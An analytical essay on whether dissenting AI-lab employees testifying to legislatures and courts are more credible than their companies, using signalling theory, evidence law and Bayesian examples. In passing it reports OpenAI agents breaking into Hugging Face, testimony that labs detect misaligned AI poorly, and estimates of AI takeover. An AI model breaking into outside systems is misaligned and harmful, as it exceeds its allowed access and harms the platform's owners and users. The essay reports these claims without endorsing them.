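# AI lab employees who break with their employers before legislators and courts: are they more credible than the companies?

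## Who has broken with an AI lab in public, and what kinds of claims they make

Since 2024, current and former employees of companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have contradicted those companies in open letters, in testimony to legislators and in court. Most say that the technology is more dangerous, or the companies less careful, than the companies admit. The companies have disputed some of these accounts and later accepted others. Legislators and judges can seldom check for themselves what happens inside an AI company, so they often have to decide whom to believe.

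On 5 October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic a month earlier, told the New York City Council he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of advanced AI (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). The same day, the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked AI companies' representatives to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, answered "I don't know" and said the number did not matter because even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable, according to KSAT, a Texas television station. Dwyer did not deny Coxon's forecast, but they disagreed about whether the companies had the situation under control, which council members could not easily check on the spot.

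A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI, after a merger with SpaceX). A *company position* is what a lab's executives, lobbyists, sworn witnesses or lawyers say on its behalf. A *dissenter* is a current or former lab employee who publicly contradicts that position before lawmakers, courts or the public. Employees who only argue in internal meetings or resign quietly don't count.

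Company positions change, so whether an employee's claim contradicts the employer depends on when it was made. On 30 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged giving the US government the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable such systems become relative to people. An employee who asked for the same things as their company that week was not contradicting it, whereas a former OpenAI researcher who backed a state safety bill in August 2024 was, because OpenAI opposed the bill.

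### Pay, dismissal and stale knowledge

Labs pay their technical staff partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units whose value follows the company's. (For years OpenAI's version was the "profit participation unit", a claim on future profits.) At American technology companies, equity usually *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over about four years. Suppose a lab grants an engineer units worth $4 million on that schedule. After eighteen months, $1.5 million has vested. If the engineer then resigns or is fired, the other $2.5 million goes back to the lab. At a company whose value is climbing fast, leaving may cost even more, because the forfeited units could be worth much more a year later.

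Vested equity also gives people a reason not to criticize a lab. A private lab's shares have no open market, so holders can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale, and the company decides who may take part. Staff had noticed this by 2024, when Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues asked AI companies in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* not to retaliate against critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit".

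A warning that brings on regulation or frightens investors also lowers the value of any shares the speaker holds. Anthropic's staff have been able to follow the market price of their shares since the company listed in mid-November 2026. About a week after the listing, the news site Axios published warnings from unnamed staff at Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in premarket trading that same day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too…*, though the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings caused the fall. A listing also weakens employees' financial tie to the company, because they can sell their shares to anyone once the lock-up ends (the period, commonly about six months, in which insiders agree not to sell).

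Equity gives staff a reason to keep quiet even after they leave, because a former employee who still holds shares gains when the lab does well. Someone who has sold all their shares, or who has gone to work for a group that campaigns on AI risk, has other interests, which may incline them toward alarm.

Current employees see the newest models and current internal messages, but the company can fire them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. The company cited mishandling of sensitive information, and the researchers called that a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Fear of being fired shows in the signatures on the 2024 letter. Five of the thirteen signers still worked at a lab, and four of those five, all at OpenAI, withheld their names.

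Former employees have no job at the lab to lose, but their knowledge goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he signed that letter. In October 2026 he told the New York council that labs were poor at noticing *misaligned* AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. He cited OpenAI's public disclosure that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His own first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's models was several generations out of date. His sense of how the company's managers take bad news has probably stayed more accurate, though managers change too. Coxon's knowledge was a month old. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who testified beside them, had left in June.

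### Whistleblowing and policy dissent

Some of these people are whistleblowers and others are policy dissenters, though newspapers tend to call them all whistleblowers. Whistleblowers report a specific wrong, usually to someone with the power to act on it. In July 2024, for example, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of securities markets, that the company's staff agreements illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators. Policy dissenters back a law or rule that their employer opposes. The former OpenAI researchers who wrote in support of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, disagreed with the company about the bill but accused nobody of a crime.

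Ordinary whistleblower laws bar retaliation against employees who report illegal conduct. Hilton and colleagues objected in 2024 that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. These laws therefore don't protect an employee who warns that a lab is doing something reckless but lawful.

CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* lists Coxon among the "whistleblowers" and highlights his statement that AI could destroy humanity by 2030. That is a prediction, and there is no office to report it to. KSAT reported that one of the bills before the Council would let whistleblowers collect part of the fines from AI companies that violate laws. The bill might well draw out reports of specific breaches, but it would not help someone in Coxon's position, whose central complaint is about where the whole industry is heading.

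### Inside facts, forecasts and policy judgements

Three kinds of claim turn up in almost every episode, often in the same speech.

An *inside fact* is a claim about what happened within a company, which records or other witnesses could confirm or refute. Turner, who had opposed Google's contract with the Pentagon, made such a claim to the New York council. He testified that he sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures, and that Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Nearly all of this can be checked against dated emails, the contract's signing date, and the accounts of the three people he named.

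A *forecast* is a claim about what AI systems will do, or when, and can be tested only by waiting. Coxon's "more likely than not" is one. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", as Gioino reported. The two men may not have had quite the same event in mind. But both had worked at frontier labs until that year, and their estimates fell on opposite sides of 50%, so inside knowledge evidently doesn't produce agreement.

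A *policy judgement* is a claim about what law or government should do. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if needed (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Company records could not prove them right, and later events might not either. Their request rests partly on forecasts and on inside facts about how capable the models are and how good the safeguards are. It also rests on a view of what governments do competently, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

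A single sentence often mixes different kinds of claims. Kokotajlo told the Council that the field's ability to notice misalignment "is already quite poor and is set to get much worse". The first half describes the present, which a lab's test results could help check, and the second half is a forecast. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. That is a loosely stated inside fact. A lab could produce its code-review logs, and the dispute would then be about how carefully people need to check the code.

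Company statements fall into the same categories. Before the hearing, an OpenAI executive wrote to the Council that the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and monitors for failures of its safeguards, which is an inside fact about OpenAI. Dwyer's "I don't know" was a refusal to forecast. Dwyer also told the members that labs should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control. That is a policy judgement, and a listener can't learn from it alone whether OpenAI could make that case for its current models.

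### Forms of dissent and their legal standing

The setting in which people speak determines what happens to them if they lie, and whether anybody gets to question them.

People who sign an open letter are not under oath, and nobody cross-examines them about it. They risk a defamation suit if they state a falsehood, or a breach of contract claim if the letter discloses confidential information. Interviews with reporters are similar, except that the reporter asks questions and the speaker can stay anonymous.

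Testimony to a legislature may be sworn or unsworn. Under New York law, lying about a material point in sworn testimony is felony perjury. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four company witnesses at the New York hearing agreed to testify under oath, three of them only after the Council threatened to subpoena them. Congressional committees do not always swear in their witnesses, but a separate federal statute makes it a crime to lie knowingly about a material matter in a committee's investigation or review. The maximum prison term is five years, the same as for federal perjury.

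Legislators question witnesses in short turns, usually without the company's files. They can also issue a subpoena, an order to appear. Kokotajlo and Turner testified in New York under subpoena, while Coxon volunteered. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, since a private contract generally does not excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena.

A declaration is a written statement signed under penalty of perjury, which US federal courts accept in place of a sworn affidavit. It exposes the writer to much harder questioning than a committee hearing does. The other side's lawyers can question the writer under oath before trial and again in front of the jury, using documents they have forced the company or the writer to hand over.

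An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" filing, comes from someone who is not a party to the case, and the court may decline to accept it. A lawyer writes and signs it. The friends take no oath and face no questions, and a court does not normally treat their account of events as evidence. As a source of inside facts, an amicus brief in federal court is therefore closer to an open letter than to testimony, unless the friends attach their own declarations.

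Perjury covers only statements that the speaker believes to be false, so someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe cannot commit perjury by predicting one, even if the prediction turns out to be wrong. An oath therefore adds weight to claims about inside facts but almost none to forecasts or policy judgements. This holds for company witnesses as much as for dissenters.

### The episodes, May 2024 to December 2026

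| Date | Who | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Former OpenAI staff, on exit agreements that barred leavers from criticising the company | Statements to the press and online |
| 4 June 2024 | Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind ("A Right to Warn") | Open letter |
| July 2024 | OpenAI whistleblowers, on the company's staff agreements | Complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission |
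| August–September 2024 | Former OpenAI researchers, then more than a hundred current and former lab staff, for SB 1047 | Open letters |
| 17 September 2024 | William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, with two others | Senate testimony |
| April 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company | Amicus brief |
| Spring 2026 | Former OpenAI insiders, at the trial of that lawsuit | Trial testimony |
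| June 2026 | Alex Turner, on Google's Pentagon contract | Resignation and a published account |
| July 2026 | 1,134 lab staff ("Pacing the Frontier") | Open letter |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | Social media posts |
| 30 September 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Senate testimony |
| 5 October 2026 | Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner | New York City Council testimony |
| October 2026 | Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired | Open letter |
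| Late November 2026 | Unnamed staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, on unreleased models | Interviews with Axios |

Not everyone who appears in these episodes is a dissenting employee. The witness list for the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) hearing also includes Helen Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board but never on its staff.

Events since October have mostly raised the demand for testimony of this kind. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). After the Axios interviews, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Amodei's essay of 30 November confirmed part of what the employees had told Axios, that Anthropic had delayed its releases and put off training its next model by six weeks, according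 to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects the party plans to investigate. In 2027, committees will probably hear from more lab employees, under oath or not, as well as company witnesses.

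Those committees will have to decide for which kinds of claims, if any, they should give a dissenter more weight than the company.

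## The view that dissenting employees are more credible than their companies

Some senators were inclined to trust the dissenters as early as 2024. At a hearing that September, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired it, called the witnesses "experts of conscience and conviction" and "insiders who have the courage to come forward", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, said that the AI executives who had testified before always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", while these witnesses had less of a stake in "painting that rosy picture".

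Three months earlier, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had made the slightly different claim that, without effective government oversight of the labs, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". This describes the employees' position and doesn't claim that they are more honest than executives. A dishonest employee would also know things that the public doesn't, so the view that dissenters are more credible needs Hawley's point about motive as well.

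### What insiders know

According to the signatories, the labs hold non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious various risks are. In 2024 the labs had weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but they usually can't tell how the lab tested it beforehand, which bad results the lab explained away, or how the unreleased successor behaves. Legislators who ignore the staff can ask only the company about these matters.

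Access varies a lot within a lab, though. At OpenAI and then Anthropic, Coxon researched pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. He would have seen clearly how fast the models were improving, but he probably knew little about what the company's lawyers told its board. Former employees who describe "the company" are often describing the few teams they dealt with.

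### What it costs to speak

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a cost makes a message believable. In its example, an employer can't observe how good job applicants are but can see how much education they have. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker applicants 1 and the better ones 0.5, in money and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A better applicant who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without it. A weaker applicant would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and does better to skip it. The employer can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education, even though in this example education makes nobody better at the job.

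Education works as a signal only because it costs weaker applicants more. If it cost everyone 0.5 a unit, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing. A *costly signal* is a statement that is informative because it would be expensive to make if it were false. So the size of a dissenter's sacrifice matters less than whether a false accuser would have to sacrifice more.

Lost equity doesn't pass that test by itself. An engineer who leaves a lab with $2.5 million of unvested units forfeits them whether the accusation that follows is true or false, and would also forfeit them by leaving quietly for a rival. Other costs are higher for a liar. If the engineer falsely says that the lab skipped a safety test, the lab can produce the test logs, and the engineer may lose a defamation suit and any chance of another job in the field. A truthful engineer may also get threatening letters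 from lawyers, but the logs will support the accusation. Spence counted psychic costs too, and most people find it harder to lie about former colleagues than to tell the truth about them.

Speaking out can also be evidence of honesty when truthful and untruthful critics would lose the same amount, if the truthful ones have more reason to accept the loss. Someone who believes a dangerous model is about to ship might give up $2.5 million to stop it, while someone with a grudge about a promotion probably wouldn't.

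News coverage of Coxon's resignation made roughly this argument. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had given up his equity to leave Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any stock vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* noted that most people who raise alarms about an employer wait until their money is safe. Coxon could have stayed two more months to secure his first instalment, then resigned and said the same things, so his decision is hard to explain as a financial calculation. He still held stock in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly as well.

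On this view, a company's reassurance is what game theorists call *cheap talk*, a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and the listener can't verify. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a better-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reports only which band the truth falls in. How much the receiver learns depends on how closely their interests match. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender and receiver who want the same thing can communicate fully, while in a zero-sum game the messages convey no information.

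A lab and a legislature both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the lab also wants to ship its models and avoid expensive rules. One would therefore expect vague company statements such as "we test our models extensively", which could be true of a lab that ran two hundred tests or one that ran twelve. When Hawley read out Altman's earlier testimony about extensive testing before release and asked Toner whether it was accurate, she replied that one could accurately describe OpenAI's activities that way, and that the question was how much testing was enough.

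Companies can be penalized for false reassurances. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, at one end of a continuum. At the other end, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Sworn company witnesses are partway toward that second end, and so are listed companies, because misleading investors can be securities fraud. People who favor the dissenters can accept this. A company whose lawyers won't let it lie can still choose which tests to mention, which makes an employee who knows about the others more useful.

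### Message discipline

Company witnesses speak for the company, and lawyers and communications staff usually review their testimony beforehand. If Dwyer had given the New York council a probability of catastrophe, newspapers would have reported it as OpenAI's estimate. Coxon could give his own estimate because he spoke only for himself.

Insiders have described a gap between what people say inside the labs and what they say outside. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) focused on subjects where that gap seemed widest. Toner told the senators that many people at the leading companies thought they might build AI about as capable as a human within 10 or 20 years, while policy discussions often treated the idea as science fiction or marketing. Two years later, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear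 in private, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly answered Coxon, writing "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he added that current models posed no such threat, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. This is good evidence for Coxon's inside claim that senior people at Anthropic hold this fear, but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified. Hubinger also wrote it while working for Anthropic, so the company can't have been very strict about what employees said publicly on this subject.

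### Statements against interest

American evidence law has a rule built on a similar idea. Lewis & Clark Law School defines *hearsay* for its students as a statement that the speaker does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Federal courts normally exclude hearsay, partly because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest, which are so damaging to the speaker's finances, or so likely to bring on a lawsuit or prosecution, that reasonable people would make them only if they believed the statements were true.

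The US Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) shows both the reasoning and its limits. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted carrying it, said it belonged to Fredel Williamson, and later refused to testify at Williamson's trial. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "even reasonable people who are not especially honest" rarely incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. But she held that the hearsay exception covers only the self-incriminating remarks. Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine qualified. His naming of Williamson was much more doubtful, because a minor participant who implicates a more important one may get a shorter sentence.

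Most dissent looks more like the second kind of remark. A tester who says "the lab skipped the test" is blaming somebody else. A tester who says "I signed off on a test that I never ran" would fit the rule best. Criticism may also hurt a speaker who still owns shares, but the loss is usually small. If a warning knocks 2% off the lab's value, an engineer with $1.5 million of vested equity loses $30,000. Resigning costs far more, but a resignation is not a statement about the test.

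The federal exception also doesn't fit procedurally, because it applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, and Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner all appeared in person. According to the New Jersey Courts, that state's version drops this requirement and also covers statements against a person's "social interest", which would fit someone about to lose most of their friends at a lab. Even then, the rule determines only whether a jury may hear the statement, and the jury must still decide whether to believe it.

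The analogy does show that the logic also applies to companies. OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face embarrassed the company, so it is more credible than the company's reassurances.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab skipped a safety test before releasing a model, and there is a particular tester who would know. If the lab did skip the test, the tester says so publicly with probability 0.10, since most people in that position keep quiet. If the lab ran the test, the tester accuses it anyway with probability 0.02, out of malice, error or confusion about what counted as the test. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

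Of 1,000 labs in this situation, about 300 skipped the test, and 30 of their testers speak out. The other 700 ran it, and 14 of their testers speak out anyway. So 30 of the 44 accusations are true, and a legislator who hears one should raise their estimate that the lab skipped the test from 30% to about 68%. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and here it is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 5 gives 15 to 7, which is the same 68%.

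The company denies the accusation with probability 0.95 if it skipped the test and 0.99 if it didn't. In 1,000 such cases, 285 denials would be false and 693 true, so a denial lowers the legislator's probability that the company skipped the test from 30% to about 29%.

| What the legislator learns | Probability if the lab skipped the test | Probability if it ran the test | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the lab skipped it (from 30%) |
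| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tester speaks out | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 68% |
| The tester keeps quiet | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 28% |
| The company denies it | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 29% |
| The company doesn't deny it | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 68% |

In this example, 71% of the company's denials are true, compared with 68% of the tester's accusations, so "more credible" is a slightly misleading description of the tester. Most denials are true because most labs ran the test, which the legislator already believed. The legislator should change their mind after an accusation but not after a denial, because companies deny such things almost regardless of the facts. If the tester speaks out and the company then denies it at the same rates as before, the legislator's confidence in the accusation only falls from 68% to 67%.

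The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If testers at labs that ran the test spoke out with probability 0.05 instead of 0.02, an accusation would raise belief only to 46%. At 0.10, it would leave belief at 30%. Access matters for the same reason. A tester who has no idea whether the lab ran the test is equally likely to make the accusation either way, so the ratio is 1 and even a sincere accusation should not change belief.

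The risk of speaking out makes an accusation more credible only if it deters a larger share of false claims than of true ones. Suppose the lab threatens to sue anyone who talks, and this halves both probabilities, to 0.05 and 0.01. The ratio is still 5, so accusations become rarer but no more believable. Likewise, legal protection that encourages truthful and mistaken testers in the same proportion makes accusations no less believable. If testers had to speak under oath, with the lab's records available, the two probabilities might fall to 0.08 and 0.005, and an accusation would then raise belief to 87%.

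### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

This argument works best for claims about what happened inside a lab. A tester can know whether the lab ran a test, and records can expose a tester who lies, so there is good reason to expect that testers are more likely to make such a claim if it is true than if it is false.

Forecasts are weaker evidence. Insiders may see early warning signs that outsiders miss, so they are perhaps somewhat more likely to predict disaster if one is coming. But they can also be sincerely wrong, and there is no log to check a forecast against. If the probability of a public warning were 0.10 when disaster is coming and 0.07 when it isn't, a warning would raise a 30% belief in disaster to 38%. That is some evidence, but far less than the tester's accusation provides.

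Coxon's sacrifice mostly supports a claim about the future. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to, according to Mint. The equity he gave up is evidence that he means it, but it doesn't show legislators whether he is right about the next few years.

The argument is least useful for policy judgements. Any risk the former OpenAI researchers took by backing SB 1047 was a sign of sincerity, but their sincerity was never much in doubt, and it had no bearing on how well a state agency would enforce the bill.

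## The view that dissenting employees deserve no extra trust

Some people who responded to Jacob Coxon in September 2026 gave him no extra credit for having worked at two labs. The best known was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most of the labs use to train their models. At a Goldman Sachs conference two days after Coxon resigned, Huang called his warnings "deeply untrue", arrogant and dismissive of other people's safety work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning*. This account comes from Brad Gerstner, an investor who was in the audience. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), Huang also called predictions of AI destroying humanity in a few years irresponsible and unscientific.

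David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a more careful argument on his podcast. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, an opinion piece that takes his side, reports that Sacks asked what Coxon had brought forward. Coxon had produced no memo and no hidden incident, and when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." The piece concludes that the press had treated his forecast as a disclosure. People who trust dissenters on inside facts can accept most of this. The harder question is whether an employee who does allege an inside fact deserves extra trust.

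Trump said his only concern about AI was losing to China (Hindustan Times, *Trump dismisses AI could 'kill us all' warning*). Days later he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He aimed these remarks at the executives who had urged restraint as well as at the researchers, so they give no reason to believe companies over their staff.

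The labs themselves have been milder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn, it accused them of mishandling information but did not argue that dissenters in general are unreliable.

### One dissenter among thousands

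The sceptics' best argument is statistical. The worked example in the previous section involved one tester, whom the legislator had in mind before anybody spoke. In real cases the accusers select themselves from the whole staff. This produces a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because those who speak out are not a random sample of those who know.

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees and has done nothing wrong, but each employee has a 1-in-1,000 chance of denouncing it anyway, out of error, spite or ideology. The chance that nobody does so is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one person will denounce the blameless lab. If real trouble raised each employee's chance to 5 in 1,000, somebody would almost certainly speak out. A legislator who thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab is in trouble, and then learns only that it has a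 dissenter, should therefore raise that estimate to just 31%.

The number of dissenters is much more informative, because a blameless lab would produce about 3 on average and a troubled one about 15.

| Employees who denounce the lab | Probability if the lab is blameless | Probability if it is in real trouble | Belief that it is in trouble (from 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 95% | over 99.9% | 31% |
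| At least 5 | 18% | 99.9% | 70% |
| At least 10 | 0.1% | 93% | over 99% |

If a committee searched thoroughly and found only one dissenter, that would count in the lab's favor, because a troubled lab would almost never have so few.

The result depends on these rates, which are invented. If both were ten times lower, a blameless lab would have at least one dissenter 26% of the time and a troubled lab 78% of the time. Learning that a lab had at least one dissenter would then raise the probability that it is troubled from 30% to 56%. Nobody knows which rates are closer to the truth, but dissent at the labs has been rare enough that the lower ones aren't absurd.

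Dissenters also have a better answer, which is that many accusations could each have come from only a few people. If someone says that the culture at a lab is reckless, any of the 3,000 employees could be the source. If someone says that the lab skipped a particular test, perhaps ten people were in a position to know, and the lab can easily show that an accuser wasn't one of them. With the original rates, the chance that at least one of those ten speaks out is about 1% at a blameless lab and 4.9% at a troubled one. The accusation then raises the probability that the lab is troubled from 30% to 68%, as in the earlier example. The selection effect therefore does little to weaken specific accusations, though it leaves vague ones with almost no value as evidence.

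On the evening Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger, its alignment lead, backed him. Joe Benton, who had left the company's safety team in late August, wrote that "we may not survive this", according to Hindustan Times. On the invented numbers, we would expect three such people even at a blameless lab. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI systems much smarter than people, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and very few people would know that as well as he does.

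Companies deliberately select their witnesses too. A lab with 3,000 employees can nearly always find one who sincerely believes that its safeguards are excellent and send that person to testify. Legislators should give the existence of such a witness as little weight as the existence of a lone critic.

### Prior beliefs and shared networks

The table assumes that employees make up their minds independently. If ten friends persuade one another, their dissent is weaker evidence than that of ten people who decided separately. Coxon and Benton, for instance, were on Britain's International Mathematical Olympiad team together.

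Some critics think the dissenters' shared background predates their lab jobs. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was worried about AI before he worked on it. He points out that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received about $20,000 from a scholarship program of Good Ventures, a foundation that is a major funder of effective altruism. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice group, has for years told young people to take jobs at labs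 and change them from within.

Goertzel grants that Coxon is sincere and technically skilled, but his objection still matters. If someone would have raised the alarm whatever they saw inside a lab, their warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms used earlier, and the public learns nothing about the lab from it.

Coxon's career fits this only partly. He spent about three years on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI, and a former colleague there described him as a "normal researcher". Hindustan Times reports that a friend who thought pretraining was dangerous for the world tried and failed to talk him out of it. That would be odd for someone who had joined in order to resign in protest. Amuse on X concedes that the fellowship and the scholarship "fit either story". Prior belief is a good reason to discount Coxon's forecast, which he might have made without ever entering a lab, but a weak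 reason to discount a claim about a test log, because the log's contents don't depend on what the accuser believed beforehand.

The critics also object to how the warning spread. According to Amuse on X, the first three people to share Coxon's thread with comments did so within 15 minutes, and all three worked for groups that campaign on AI policy. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, recommended more than $2 million in 2025 for Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes a similar charge about other groups. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. Such a network helps explain how the thread drew more than 123 million views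 within a day, but it doesn't bear on whether the thread was true.

Anthropic has the same ties. In early 2026 nearly 30 of its employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker from the same movement.) Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from that grantmaker, then called Open Philanthropy, to a job designing the character of Anthropic's AI model. Anyone who discounts Coxon because of these connections has to discount Anthropic's statements about AI risk as well.

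The critics also disagree about what the network wants. Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. Amuse on X replies, in effect, that the regulations wouldn't cripple them, because expensive rules keep out smaller rivals and open-source projects. If so, a lab gains when a former employee demands regulation, and legislators should be warier of warnings that benefit the speaker's old employer. That reason for wariness doesn't apply to an employee who says the lab skipped a test, because the claim doesn't benefit the lab.

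### Jobs, grudges and attention

Dissenters have to earn a living after they break with their employers, and their new work can give them a financial interest in their claims. Kokotajlo runs an organization whose funding depends on people taking AI risk seriously. According to Goertzel, Coxon told TIME magazine that he hoped to do similar work. A move to a rival lab creates a more direct conflict. Todor Markov, one of the former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, had by then joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers and staff. People may well choose these jobs because of what they already believe, as defenders usually reply, but a salary makes it harder for them to change their minds later.

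Company leaders have far more at stake. Transformer cites an estimate that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about 1.8% of the company, which was worth $6.8 billion at its February 2026 valuation. A warning that knocked 2% off the price would cost each of them about $137 million, compared with $30,000 for the engineer in the previous section. (The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive but leaves them with a reason to want more to give.)

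The outside critics aren't neutral either. At the conference where he criticized Coxon, Huang forecast that the world would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, much of which would go to Nvidia. Fortune (2025) described a New York Times investigation into hundreds of investments that Sacks had made, mostly through his own firm.

It is fair to worry that a grievance biases employees whom a lab has fired or overruled. An angry employee is more likely to read an innocent delay as a cover-up. But anger also leads honest people to speak up, and those who lost an internal argument are often the only ones who will describe it. Coxon doesn't seem to have had a grievance against Anthropic. A lab that has just fired its accuser also has reason to speak badly of them, so its account of the dismissal deserves the same skepticism.

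Dissenters also gain attention by speaking out. A US senator cited Coxon's first post within 15 hours. The Wall Street Journal had published its story 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so he must have known he would get national coverage, though he says the scale of it surprised him. This attention makes his forfeited equity look less like a pure sacrifice. It also rewards dramatic claims over useful ones. "AI could kill us all" spreads much further than "my team had three days for a test that needed ten", although legislators could do more with the second. Labs also give reporters stories in advance and like dramatic claims, especially about how powerful their products are.

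### The limits of what engineers know

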